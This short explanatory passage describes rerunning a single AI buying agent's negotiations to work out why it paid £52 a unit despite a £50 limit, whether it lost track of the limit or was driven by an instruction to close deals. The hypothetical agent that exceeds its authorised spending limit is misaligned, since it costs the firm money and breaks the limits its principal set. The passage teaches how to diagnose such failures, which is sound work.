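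Reruns are much easier with a single agent. If a firm's buying agent pays £52 a unit despite a limit of £50, the firm can repeat the negotiation fifty times with the limit restated before every offer. If the agent stops overpaying, it had probably lost track of the limit. If it still overpays, the firm can try removing any mention of closing the deal from the agent's instructions. The firm can run these tests only if it kept the instructions and messages and has access to the same version of the model.
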